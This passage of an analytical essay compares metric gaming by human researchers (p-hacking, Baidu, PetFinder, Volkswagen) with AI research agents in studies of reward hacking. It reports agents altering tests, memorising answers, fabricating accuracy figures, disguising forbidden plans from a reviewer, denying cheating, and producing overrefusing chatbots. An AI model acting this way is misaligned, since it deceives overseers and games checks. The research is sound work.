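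Self-reports have other weaknesses. At the institutions where the team could calculate a response rate, only about 21% of the Dutch researchers responded, and those who didn't may behave differently. Researchers also seem to conceal the worst conduct most. In the American survey, the charity incentive barely changed admissions of leaving out measures but raised admissions of falsification from 0.6% to 1.7%, though that difference could be due to chance. When John and colleagues combined the admissions with respondents' estimates about their colleagues, the figure for falsification rose to 9%.

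Researchers who admit to a questionable practice may have used it only rarely. In a smaller survey that John and colleagues ran at a conference, 64% of the admissions were to having done something "once or twice". *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 4,700 researchers in five countries and found that involvement in questionable research practices was widespread but not systematic.

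The main difficulty in applying these surveys to premise 2 is that they count people, while the premise is about solutions. A psychologist who once left out a measure adds a full admission to the count, even if there were a hundred worse exploits that they never considered. A questionnaire also can't reveal an unfamiliar exploit, because it can only list practices its designers already know.

### How much can selection achieve?

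Small choices, such as leaving out a measure, can together greatly increase the chance of a false positive, meaning a significant result when no effect exists. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed this with computer simulations and two real experiments. By convention, psychologists accept a 5% chance of a false positive. When a simulated researcher could use four questionable practices, the chance was about 60%, according to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a Replication Index post critical of the paper.

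The number rises quickly because the choices multiply. Suppose a researcher can use either of two outcome measures, stop early or collect more data, adjust for sex or not, and compare any two of three experimental groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). The true figure is lower because they reuse much of the same data.

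This is a small metric search done by hand, but a careful colleague might have planned any of the 24 analyses from the start, so a reader who sees only the reported one can't tell that the others existed. The researcher may not think of it as cheating, but only as settling on the analysis that seemed to work.

The 60% figure applies when there is no real effect and the researcher is willing to use all four practices. Many researchers study real effects, and few are likely to use all four, so the figure does not mean that 60% of published findings are false.

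### Many tries at a benchmark

In machine learning, the corresponding practice is to test many versions of a model and report the best. The ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing what photographs show, limited each team to two submissions a week to its test server. That allowed about 48 submissions over 24 weeks in 2014 and 2015, but a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 in that time, according to the organizers' statement, ImageNet (2015).

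Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, 0.22 percentage points better than its nearest rival, judging by the figures in the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*. The organizers explained that making so many submissions lets a team pick the best of several near-identical models and use the test data to guide its later research. They estimated that picking the best model would bring a small but potentially significant advantage, which could have mattered with such a narrow lead.

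The organizers noticed the irregular submissions on their server. They asked the team to stay out of the challenge for 12 months, and the team apologized for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed the team's lead scientist, Ren Wu (Chen, *Baidu fires scientist*). Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

Ten years later, a similar practice caused a dispute but no punishments. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and ranks language models by which answers people prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models there and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

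Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They contacted the organizers because their model seemed to get fewer comparisons than its rivals, and the organizers told them about private testing. They then collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site and worked out which companies the anonymous models came from.

To test how much a second try could raise a score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained 17 points.

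Arena's *Our Response* disputes the size of the advantage. It attributes simulated gains of 100 points or more to an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It also argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to identify the best model.

Private testing can both find a better model and exaggerate its quality. Suppose the variants' true quality and the random error in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 28 points above the average one. On average, half of that lead will be real, and the other half will disappear when the model is scored on fresh votes.

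Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, openly allows every company to test several variants before release. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Baidu and Meta both tried many versions, but Baidu circumvented a written limit to do so, whereas Meta had no such limit.

### Stolen answers

The winning team in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, cheated by building hidden test answers into its program. The contest was for the Malaysian pet-adoption site PetFinder.my, which wanted a program to predict how quickly people would adopt an animal from its online profile. The team had obtained the answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and stored them in encoded form. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*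 reports that the team hid the decoding in layers of code with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The team used only some of the answers so that its score would look realistic.

A winning program in PetFinder.my's Kaggle contest scored 0.912 out of 1. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth while still at school, later volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning programs. Nine months after the contest, Minixhofer found answers hidden in the program's code and calculated that without them it would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the member it held mainly responsible, who also lost a job at a software company. Pleskov said the motive was Kaggle's ranking points rather than the $10,000 prize.

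### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to pass US regulators' tests, which had stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those in charge realized they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want, and decided to cheat on the tests.

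Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized the pattern and switched the car to a mode that met the emission limits. The software also used clues such as steering wheel position and air pressure, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

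The exploit, which paid engineers built, closely resembles one that evolved through mutation and selection in Charles Ofria's digital organisms. Those organisms stopped copying themselves when they met the inputs of the test environment. An exploit can therefore seem alien when evolution finds it and still be something that people do.

Laboratory tests were almost useless for finding Volkswagen's software, since it kept emissions low during those tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements showing far higher emissions than the laboratory tests had. Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations before the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In 2025 a German court convicted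 four former managers, who could still appeal, and sentenced one to four and a half years in prison, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025).

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential Volkswagen defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in another carmaker's vehicle, the Fiat 500X.

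### Exploits that pass for normal work

Most of the admitted practices, and what Baidu and Meta did, consist of selecting, omitting or repeating. These exploits use the same steps as honest research, and the result looks like normal work because most of it is normal work.

The PetFinder team and Volkswagen went beyond choosing among honest results. Each built something whose only purpose was to beat the test, and each tried to make it pass for normal work by giving the code an innocent label. *This is how Volkswagen cheated US, European emission tests* (Nature World News, 2017) reports that Volkswagen's code was called the "acoustic condition", as if it controlled the sound of the engine. The PetFinder disguise was far from perfect, since the entry scored more than twice what it would have scored honestly.

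Something other than convenience must account for much of the gap between selective reporting and falsification. Even the 9% estimate for falsification is far below the 67% that John and colleagues reached in the same way for reporting only the studies that worked. Reporting the best version of an analysis takes no extra effort, because researchers already analyse their data in several ways during ordinary work. But falsification is easy too, since changing a few numbers in a spreadsheet takes less time than collecting more data and raises the score more reliably. The low defensibility ratings suggest that conscience explains part of the gap.

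Fear of detection may also restrain researchers. In the Dutch survey, each standard deviation increase in researchers' belief that reviewers would catch questionable practices was associated with about 38% lower odds of having fabricated or falsified anything. The same belief had almost no association with frequent questionable practices. Reviewers may therefore deter fraud without deterring selection, but this is only a correlation, and honest researchers may have more faith in reviewers.

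In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) openly gamed a cancer-screening contest by working out the hidden answers from the scores reported after each submission. In the contest's first stage, this method achieved a perfect score and fourth place out of 848. Whitehill published the method as a demonstration, so using it did no reputational harm and may have helped. This single case suggests that people can devise exploits unlike normal work, and will use them when they don't need to hide the result.

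### The cases nobody finds

Exposing these exploits took more than the score: server records, a rival reading the winning code, a collection of votes and a test on real roads. Exploits that leave no such traces probably stay hidden, so the record is skewed toward those that do.

Suppose researchers use 1,000 exploits that look like normal work and 20 blatant ones, and others detect 1% of the first kind and 90% of the second. The record of detected exploits will then contain 10 that look normal and 18 that are blatant. Anyone who read only that record would conclude that most exploits are blatant, although 98% look normal. Anonymous surveys, despite their low response rates, are therefore better evidence than scandals of how common selection is.

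There may also be a bias in the other direction, since the lack of published cases doesn't prove that people never try such things. If a student proposed the chatbot that refuses everything, a supervisor would quickly reject it and nobody would write an article about it.

Premise 2 therefore holds better for blatant degenerate solutions than for those that pass for normal work. Researchers seem to avoid most of the blatant ones, but many use the others. The constraints' effect on which exploits people choose is clearer than their effect on whether people exploit a metric at all. So an AI research agent should be compared with a scientist who has, at least once or twice, reported whichever analysis came out best, rather than with a perfectly honest one.

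## AI agents and human researchers working on the same metrics

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 meet some of the conditions for a fair test of premise 3, that automated search lacks human constraints or gives them less weight. In some, people worked on the same metric as AI agents but made far fewer attempts. In others, examiners checked every attempt but only agents took part.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

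Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 included a small comparison with humans. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how a strong model can learn a task well when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The weak model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and the strong model learns from those labels. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

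The metric is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Write W for the weak teacher's accuracy, C for the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and S for its accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher by some new method. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

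Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, these results would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents also worked longer. Even if both authors had worked eight hours every day, their total would have been 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

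The 0.97 probably overstates the performance of the agents' method somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test data. To see whether the ideas worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them, developed on chat data, to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training system, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of a particular dataset or model.

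The agents found four kinds of exploit:

- **Dataset shortcuts.** They noticed, for example, that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often the correct one.
- **Seed picking.** They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- **Recovering labels.** They worked out the correct answers to some test questions from changes in the score.
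- **Running the code.** On the programming problems, they tested the programs directly instead of learning to judge them.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, although they had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game. For instance, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess whether a program was correct from its difficulty alone. The agents grouped the programs by the language model that had written them and found which groups were more often correct. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

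Any sensible programmer would run a program to find out whether it works, so an agent might do the same without treating it as cheating. It counts as an exploit here only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, and an agent that runs the code no longer needs the teacher.

The study records no exploits by the two human authors. This is weak evidence of restraint, because they were tuning methods that other people had published and knew what the experiment was for. Wen and colleagues also don't count how often the agents used each exploit, so the study shows which exploits agents will try but gives no rate for either group.

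### Ten alignment failures and 39 flagged methods

In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each method involved training a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks.

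After each run, one language model searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating, and another reviewed what the first flagged. They found 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. Some cases fall into more than one category, so the counts below add up to 44.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
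| Built training data that imitated the benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 | 21% |

One agent that resubmitted its method described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only the reruns succeeded, and only one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard, with a method that was already good. Chen and colleagues did not report any flagged method as a winner.

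The 2.4% includes attempts that an agent later abandoned or that the safeguards blocked, but not cheating that the monitors missed. It is a rate per method, and the search for each failure covered about 160 methods. If cheating were spread evenly, a search of that size would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.976¹⁶⁰). Reruns probably came in clusters, so the real chance may be lower.

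The 2.4% also can't be compared with the surveys in which half of psychologists admitted to reporting only the studies that worked, because those surveys counted people rather than attempts.

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. But the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed and couldn't revise them.

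This design doesn't let the study measure how often human researchers cheat, because they received no scores and so couldn't rerun a method to get a luckier one. A second expert also reviewed every idea and could request changes or reject it, so an idea that broke the rules would probably not have reached the final 30.

Cost is one likely reason for the missing comparison. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. Paying all 28 researchers for the 48 hours that each agent was allowed would have cost about $200,000.

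### Models that refuse too much

Chen and colleagues' results include a close counterpart to the hypothetical chatbot that refuses everything. In one experiment, separate teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark of harmful requests, with the study's check on needless refusals in place.

Without this check, the search would have favoured worse chatbots. On the HarmBench benchmark, the methods that failed the check closed 80% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 29% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, another benchmark, the figures were 95% and 43%. The most extreme model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

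Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, using simulated conversations instead of fixed benchmarks. In the first search, 69 of 340 submissions refused too much, as did 84 of 227 in the second. The top submission in the first search scored 48 points but refused too much, while the best acceptable one scored 22.

Most of these models were far from refusing everything. On a scale where 1 means no needless refusal and 10 means refusing a plainly harmless request, the 48-point model averaged 1.9. A developer could easily release a model like that by accident. Some of the human researchers' ideas also failed a check, but for damaging the model's general abilities. Such damage is bad luck in a single attempt, but a search that keeps the highest scorer can select a model because of it.

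So an agent can reach a degenerate solution without cheating, as in the invented example, and a monitor for dishonest reasoning might not flag any of its steps.

### Where people and agents took the same test

Human experts and AI agents both worked on the machine-learning research problems in METR's RE-Bench (2024), so it is a natural source for a direct comparison. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) notes that RE-Bench reports attempts by agents to game the scoring. Testing premise 3 would require counting the human experts' exploits by the same method and comparing the two.

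Testing a metric on people doesn't guarantee that agents will respect its intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the organization had tested its tasks on both people and agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. Newer models still raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding the answer that the scorer used to check their work.

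A similar contrast appears in a hiring test at Anthropic, which asks applicants to write a program that uses as few processor cycles as possible. Anthropic also tried the test on successive Claude models, and had to redesign it when they did too well. After releasing the original version as a public challenge, Anthropic warned that every first-day solution below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier.

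People had presumably sent in those solutions, so they either hadn't noticed the change or didn't mind it. The warning doesn't include the number of invalid entries or the rate of cheating among applicants who worked without AI. Applicants also had a reason not to cheat that the models lacked, since the company was deciding whether to hire them.

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, people and agents competed on one leaderboard, with more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Many participants used agents, so an entry that broke the rules could reflect a person's decision, an agent's, or both.

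### Memorizing the answers

Agents can differ greatly on the same metric. Askarbekuly and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that recognizes which verses of the Quran a person has recited. The program has to divide an error-filled automatic transcript into verses. The score measures mistakes, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

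| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 0.062 to 0.088 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Experiments used | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 in every run | 19, 39 and 41 |

Codex's advantage came largely from memorization. When its program made a mistake, the scoring report showed the correct verse, and Codex added special cases for particular recordings. One program, for example, matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Two of Codex's three programs scored better than the official answers would have, because two of those answers were inconsistent with the scoring rules.

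The number of experiments explains part of the difference. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments and gained the rest of its lead later. But a lack of opportunity does not explain Claude Code's restraint. It chose to stop with more than half of its experiments unused, and it explicitly refused to write special cases for individual recordings. The instructions did not forbid special cases, although they asked for the simpler of two equally good solutions.

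Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed the set-up in four ways. They kept some recordings as a held-out test, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the scoring report and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent memorized answers after that. Because they made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered.

On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs recognized and divided the verses better than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. So the agent that had exploited the first metric also did better on this part of the real task. However, one of Codex's programs mistook a recording of something else for a recitation, which none of Claude Code's programs did.

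The only human work scored on this metric was the program already in use, which developers had improved by hand over several months. It scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.079 for the best agent's program. Its developers had never tried to optimize this score, so they had no reason to game it. Three runs per agent on one task are too few to establish a lasting difference between the two companies' agents.

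### Planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three prediction tasks, each built with a shortcut, to measure how often agents use the shortcut when they are free to ignore it.

In one task, the data contain groups of related examples, such as several readings from one device. A program can look up the device's earlier results instead of learning a general rule, which works on the public test but fails on new devices. In another, the public test contains near-copies of the training examples, so a program can copy their answers. In the last, the answers are coin flips, so no honest method can expect to get more than 50% right, and any higher score comes from fitting the public answers or from luck.

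Seven agents made 180 runs each, and two language models judged the results. The models found that the agent had hacked the task in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate was 82.5% with related examples, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Kimi K2.5 had recorded no experiments in more than half of its judged runs.

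Some of these cases may be honest mistakes. If a company will keep predicting results for the same devices, using each device's history is good practice. The sample experiment log entries in the agents' instructions included averaging by group, though as an idea that had failed. The judges also counted a result as hacking if ordinary optimization had produced a program that worked only on the public test.

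This explanation is less convincing for the half of the runs in which the instructions warned against such shortcuts, including overlap between related examples. The average rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven models showed no significant change.

Again, there is no comparison with people. Prasad and colleagues point out that overlap between related examples is one of the most common errors in scientific fields that use machine learning. If human data analysts took the same shortcut in 80% of their attempts, the agents' 82.5% would be a failing inherited from humans, whereas a human rate of 10% would be strong evidence for premise 3.

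The rate of exploits also depends heavily on the task. In preliminary trials, Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating when agents improved how a language model is trained from scratch, even under pressure to produce impressive results. When the task was to improve a finished model's benchmark score, none of four runs cheated under the original rules. After the researchers removed four rules that forbade specific cheats, four of five runs cheated, in several cases by training on the test questions. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

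Teams of Claude agents have also behaved very differently depending on whether the score could still rise. One team had to improve a blog post that AI judges scored. The agents soon concluded that the scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text repeatedly to get a new high score. Another team had to implant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. Its metric reached the maximum almost immediately. The agents then devised harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. A second run of this experiment went much the same way.

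### Familiar and unfamiliar exploits

The table lists the main exploits from these studies as familiar if they closely match a case in the record of human research described earlier or a precedent that Prasad and colleagues cite, and as unfamiliar otherwise.

| Exploit | Closest human case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Using accidental patterns in the data | Contest winners who used leaked information | Familiar |
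| Rerunning a method or picking lucky seeds | Baidu's submissions to ImageNet | Familiar |
| Recovering hidden answers from scores | Whitehill's cancer-screening demonstration | Familiar |
| Imitating the benchmark in training data | Training sets derived from benchmarks | Familiar |
| Disguising a forbidden method | The PetFinder team's innocent-looking code | Familiar |
| Storing answers in the program | The PetFinder team's hidden answers | Familiar |
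| Running programs instead of learning to judge them | No close match | Unfamiliar |
| Altering the tests | No close match | Unfamiliar |
| Refusing nearly all requests | No close match | Unfamiliar |

Six of the nine kinds are familiar. The familiar share is higher among individual cases, where they have been counted. All 39 cases that Chen and colleagues flagged belong to familiar kinds, as does the memorization in all three of Codex's first runs. BaitBench doesn't add to this count because its designers chose shortcuts with human precedents.

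Two of the three unfamiliar kinds are borderline. Programmers run code all the time, and some have surely disabled a test that their program kept failing, even if no case appears in the research record. Counting both as familiar would raise the familiar share to eight in nine. The only unfamiliar kind left would be the nearly useless chatbot, which differs from human work mainly in degree, since overcautious models are common. Outside these research tasks, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents that hacked real companies, often while recognizing that the hacking had nothing to do with their assignment.

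The evidence so far better fits the weaker version of premise 4, in which agents mostly produce the same exploits as people, but in larger numbers. However, the detection methods are more likely to catch familiar exploits. Chen and colleagues' monitor used a list of known kinds of cheating, with one open category for anything else, so an exploit that no person had thought of would be the hardest to detect.

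At least three of the four kinds of exploit in the weak-to-strong experiment have human precedents, yet none of the researchers predicted them. They knew the problem well and had searched their data for patterns that an agent might use. But the precedents came from other settings, such as photograph contests and cancer screening, and nothing about their own metric gave them reason to expect the same exploits there.

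## Whether language-model agents lack the constraints or override them

Most experiments with research agents recorded only what the agents did. If an agent submitted the chatbot that refuses everything, the record wouldn't show whether the agent had missed the fault or had seen it and submitted the chatbot anyway.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the agent never learned that such a chatbot is worthless, so it reports the perfect score as a success. Another is that the agent could explain the fault if asked, but the instruction to raise the score has more influence on what it does. The third is that training weakened a constraint the agent would otherwise have followed. If exploits scored well during reinforcement learning, the model learned to use them.

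The training explanation says where a low weight came from, so both can be true. They still make partly different predictions.

| | Ignorance | Low weight | Weakened by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks the agent about the exploit | It sees nothing wrong | It recognizes the fault | It recognizes the fault |
| The instructions state the constraint | Exploits fall sharply | Exploits fall little, unless breaking the rule seems costly | The same as for low weight |
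| Honest success becomes harder | Little change | More exploits | More exploits |
| Training on scores continues | No particular trend | No particular trend | More exploits |

An agent could also be unaware of one constraint and give little weight to another. For example, it might use a trick that it knows a benchmark's makers would object to, but be unable to tell that a layout of underground rocks is absurd.

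### What published research leaves out

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that agents lack the constraints. It argues that language models learn from a scientific literature that omits much of what scientists know. Its main example is the search for solid materials that could carry charge inside a battery. Researchers in that field know which published recipes need undocumented adjustments, and which candidate materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. They can also recognize a result that looks too clean, an example of the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described. Little of this is published, so an agent can't recover most of it by searching the literature.

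Journals also publish few failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and others, who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed chemical syntheses. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds, so the failures evidently contained useful information. In a simulated discovery task by Ding and Li, language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

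That second finding concerns the part of a plausibility prior that makes researchers distrust a result. An agent trained only on accounts of experiments that worked may be poor at recognizing a spurious success. The argument is less convincing for the constraint of respecting a benchmark's spirit, because machine-learning researchers often write about leaked test data and inflated scores. Bisht and colleagues also limit their claims to the natural sciences and accept that agents do better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds.

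They also argue that the danger is smaller because developers usually adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, which pulls its proposals towards the consensus. An agent trained this way might fail to recognize an outlandish exploit but also be unlikely to propose one.

### When the agent already knows the rule

METR concluded that ignorance did not explain the reward hacking in its 2025 tests. The models showed that they knew their behaviour was not what users wanted, and they disavowed cheating strategies when asked.

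This evidence isn't conclusive by itself, because answering a question afterwards is easier than remembering a rule while working, and people too can know a rule without thinking of it at the time. METR therefore tried stating the rule in advance in the task where OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a training script. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
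| Original | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The counterintuitive rise to 95% may be noise. All the figures are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 attempts per version. With so few attempts, a gap as wide as that between 80% and 95% would arise by chance about one time in three. It is safer to conclude that none of the requests helped much.

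When the BlueDot participant repeated the task, a specific instruction to train a model instead of copying the reference made no difference. This suggests that o3 didn't ignore the vaguer instruction to use "methods the designer likely intended" merely because it couldn't tell which methods those were. Threatening disqualification, however, greatly reduced the hacking. We would expect these results if o3 recognized the constraint but gave it little weight.

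Other models respond better to rules. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, though it rose in four models. That set listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, so the models may have cheated less because they learned what was forbidden or because of the threat. As web searches became less common, the remaining cheating shifted towards probing the computers that ran the test. Some agents seem to have treated the ban on searching as a ban on one method rather than on cheating in general.

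A model's denial that it cheated is harder to interpret, because the model may not have realized it cheated or may be hiding it. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### The reasons agents write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal whether an exploit was an accident. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that had both an honest solution and an available shortcut. The instructions mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. In 72% of reward-hacking cases, the model wrote down an explicit reason for what it was doing.

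In one task, o3 had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. It listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader, and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never opened the trained model, so it invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the model. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available.

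These reasons show that most of the exploits were deliberate, but not that the agents considered them wrong. Thaman suggests that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. o3 may have sincerely seen its exploit that way, since a file in the task folder could look like part of the materials. That is much harder to believe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was told to train a model but looked for what the checker would miss. An agent that misunderstood the task would have had no reason to invent realistic figures.

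Rogero quotes more explicit notes, in which OpenAI models decided to cheat during training. One proposed to "fudge" by making a checking function always return true, and another ended its plan with "Let's hack." Such words imply disapproval, so the models had at least learned how people describe this conduct.

### When honest work can't succeed

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. Suppose the specification asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but one test expects the answer 3 when the numbers are 3 and 8. A correct program fails that test, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification, for example by treating that pair as a special case or by changing the test. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, without anyone having to judge the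 intent behind each program.

The design of *ImpossibleBench* can mislead if the agent thinks the specification is out of date and the test is right, which is sometimes the case in real software. It also measures something narrower than Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. According to Thaman, *ImpossibleBench* tests whether a model will fabricate a solution when none exists, while the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests whether it will take a shortcut when it could have done the work.

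How often agents cheat varies by model. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. A smaller experiment, *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, tested four models in 24 situations. Once the task became impossible, GPT-5-mini hacked it consistently, while Llama-4-maverick rarely did. Agents often hacked even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failure. Ignorance of the constraint can't explain the cases where an agent had read the prohibition and described its own action as dishonest.

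A simple model shows why difficulty matters. Let v be the value the agent places on a high score, h the chance that honest work achieves one, and w the weight it gives to the constraint. If an exploit is sure to succeed and both routes take the same effort, the agent uses the exploit when

v · (1 − h) > w.

With v = 1 and w = 0.3, the agent works honestly on an easy task where h = 0.9, because the exploit would gain only 0.1, which is less than w. It cheats on a hard task where h = 0.4, because the exploit would gain 0.6, which is more than w. An agent with no constraint (w = 0) would use the exploit on both tasks.

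Thaman found that models that almost never hacked the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Their restraint was real, but it held only while they could still find honest solutions. Harder tasks may also lead agents to explore more and so discover more exploits, which would explain part of the increase even if the agents were no more willing to use them.

An agent's willingness to cheat also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid found that few agents broke a rule against cheating when they worked alone, but most did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When Vaid connected agents in networks of 256 and let each see its neighbours' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing a cheat can teach an agent how to do it, but the agent still knows the rule, so the rule must have had less influence once another agent nearby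 had broken it.

### How training on scores could weaken a constraint

If agents know the constraints but give them little weight, reinforcement learning is the obvious suspect.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often.

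The experimenters had taught each version both sets of wishes, so the later versions had information about what people wanted. They weighted it differently from the earlier versions. This is the strongest evidence for the training explanation, although it comes from a single run of one model. The released o3 also had safety training, which may have offset some of the change.

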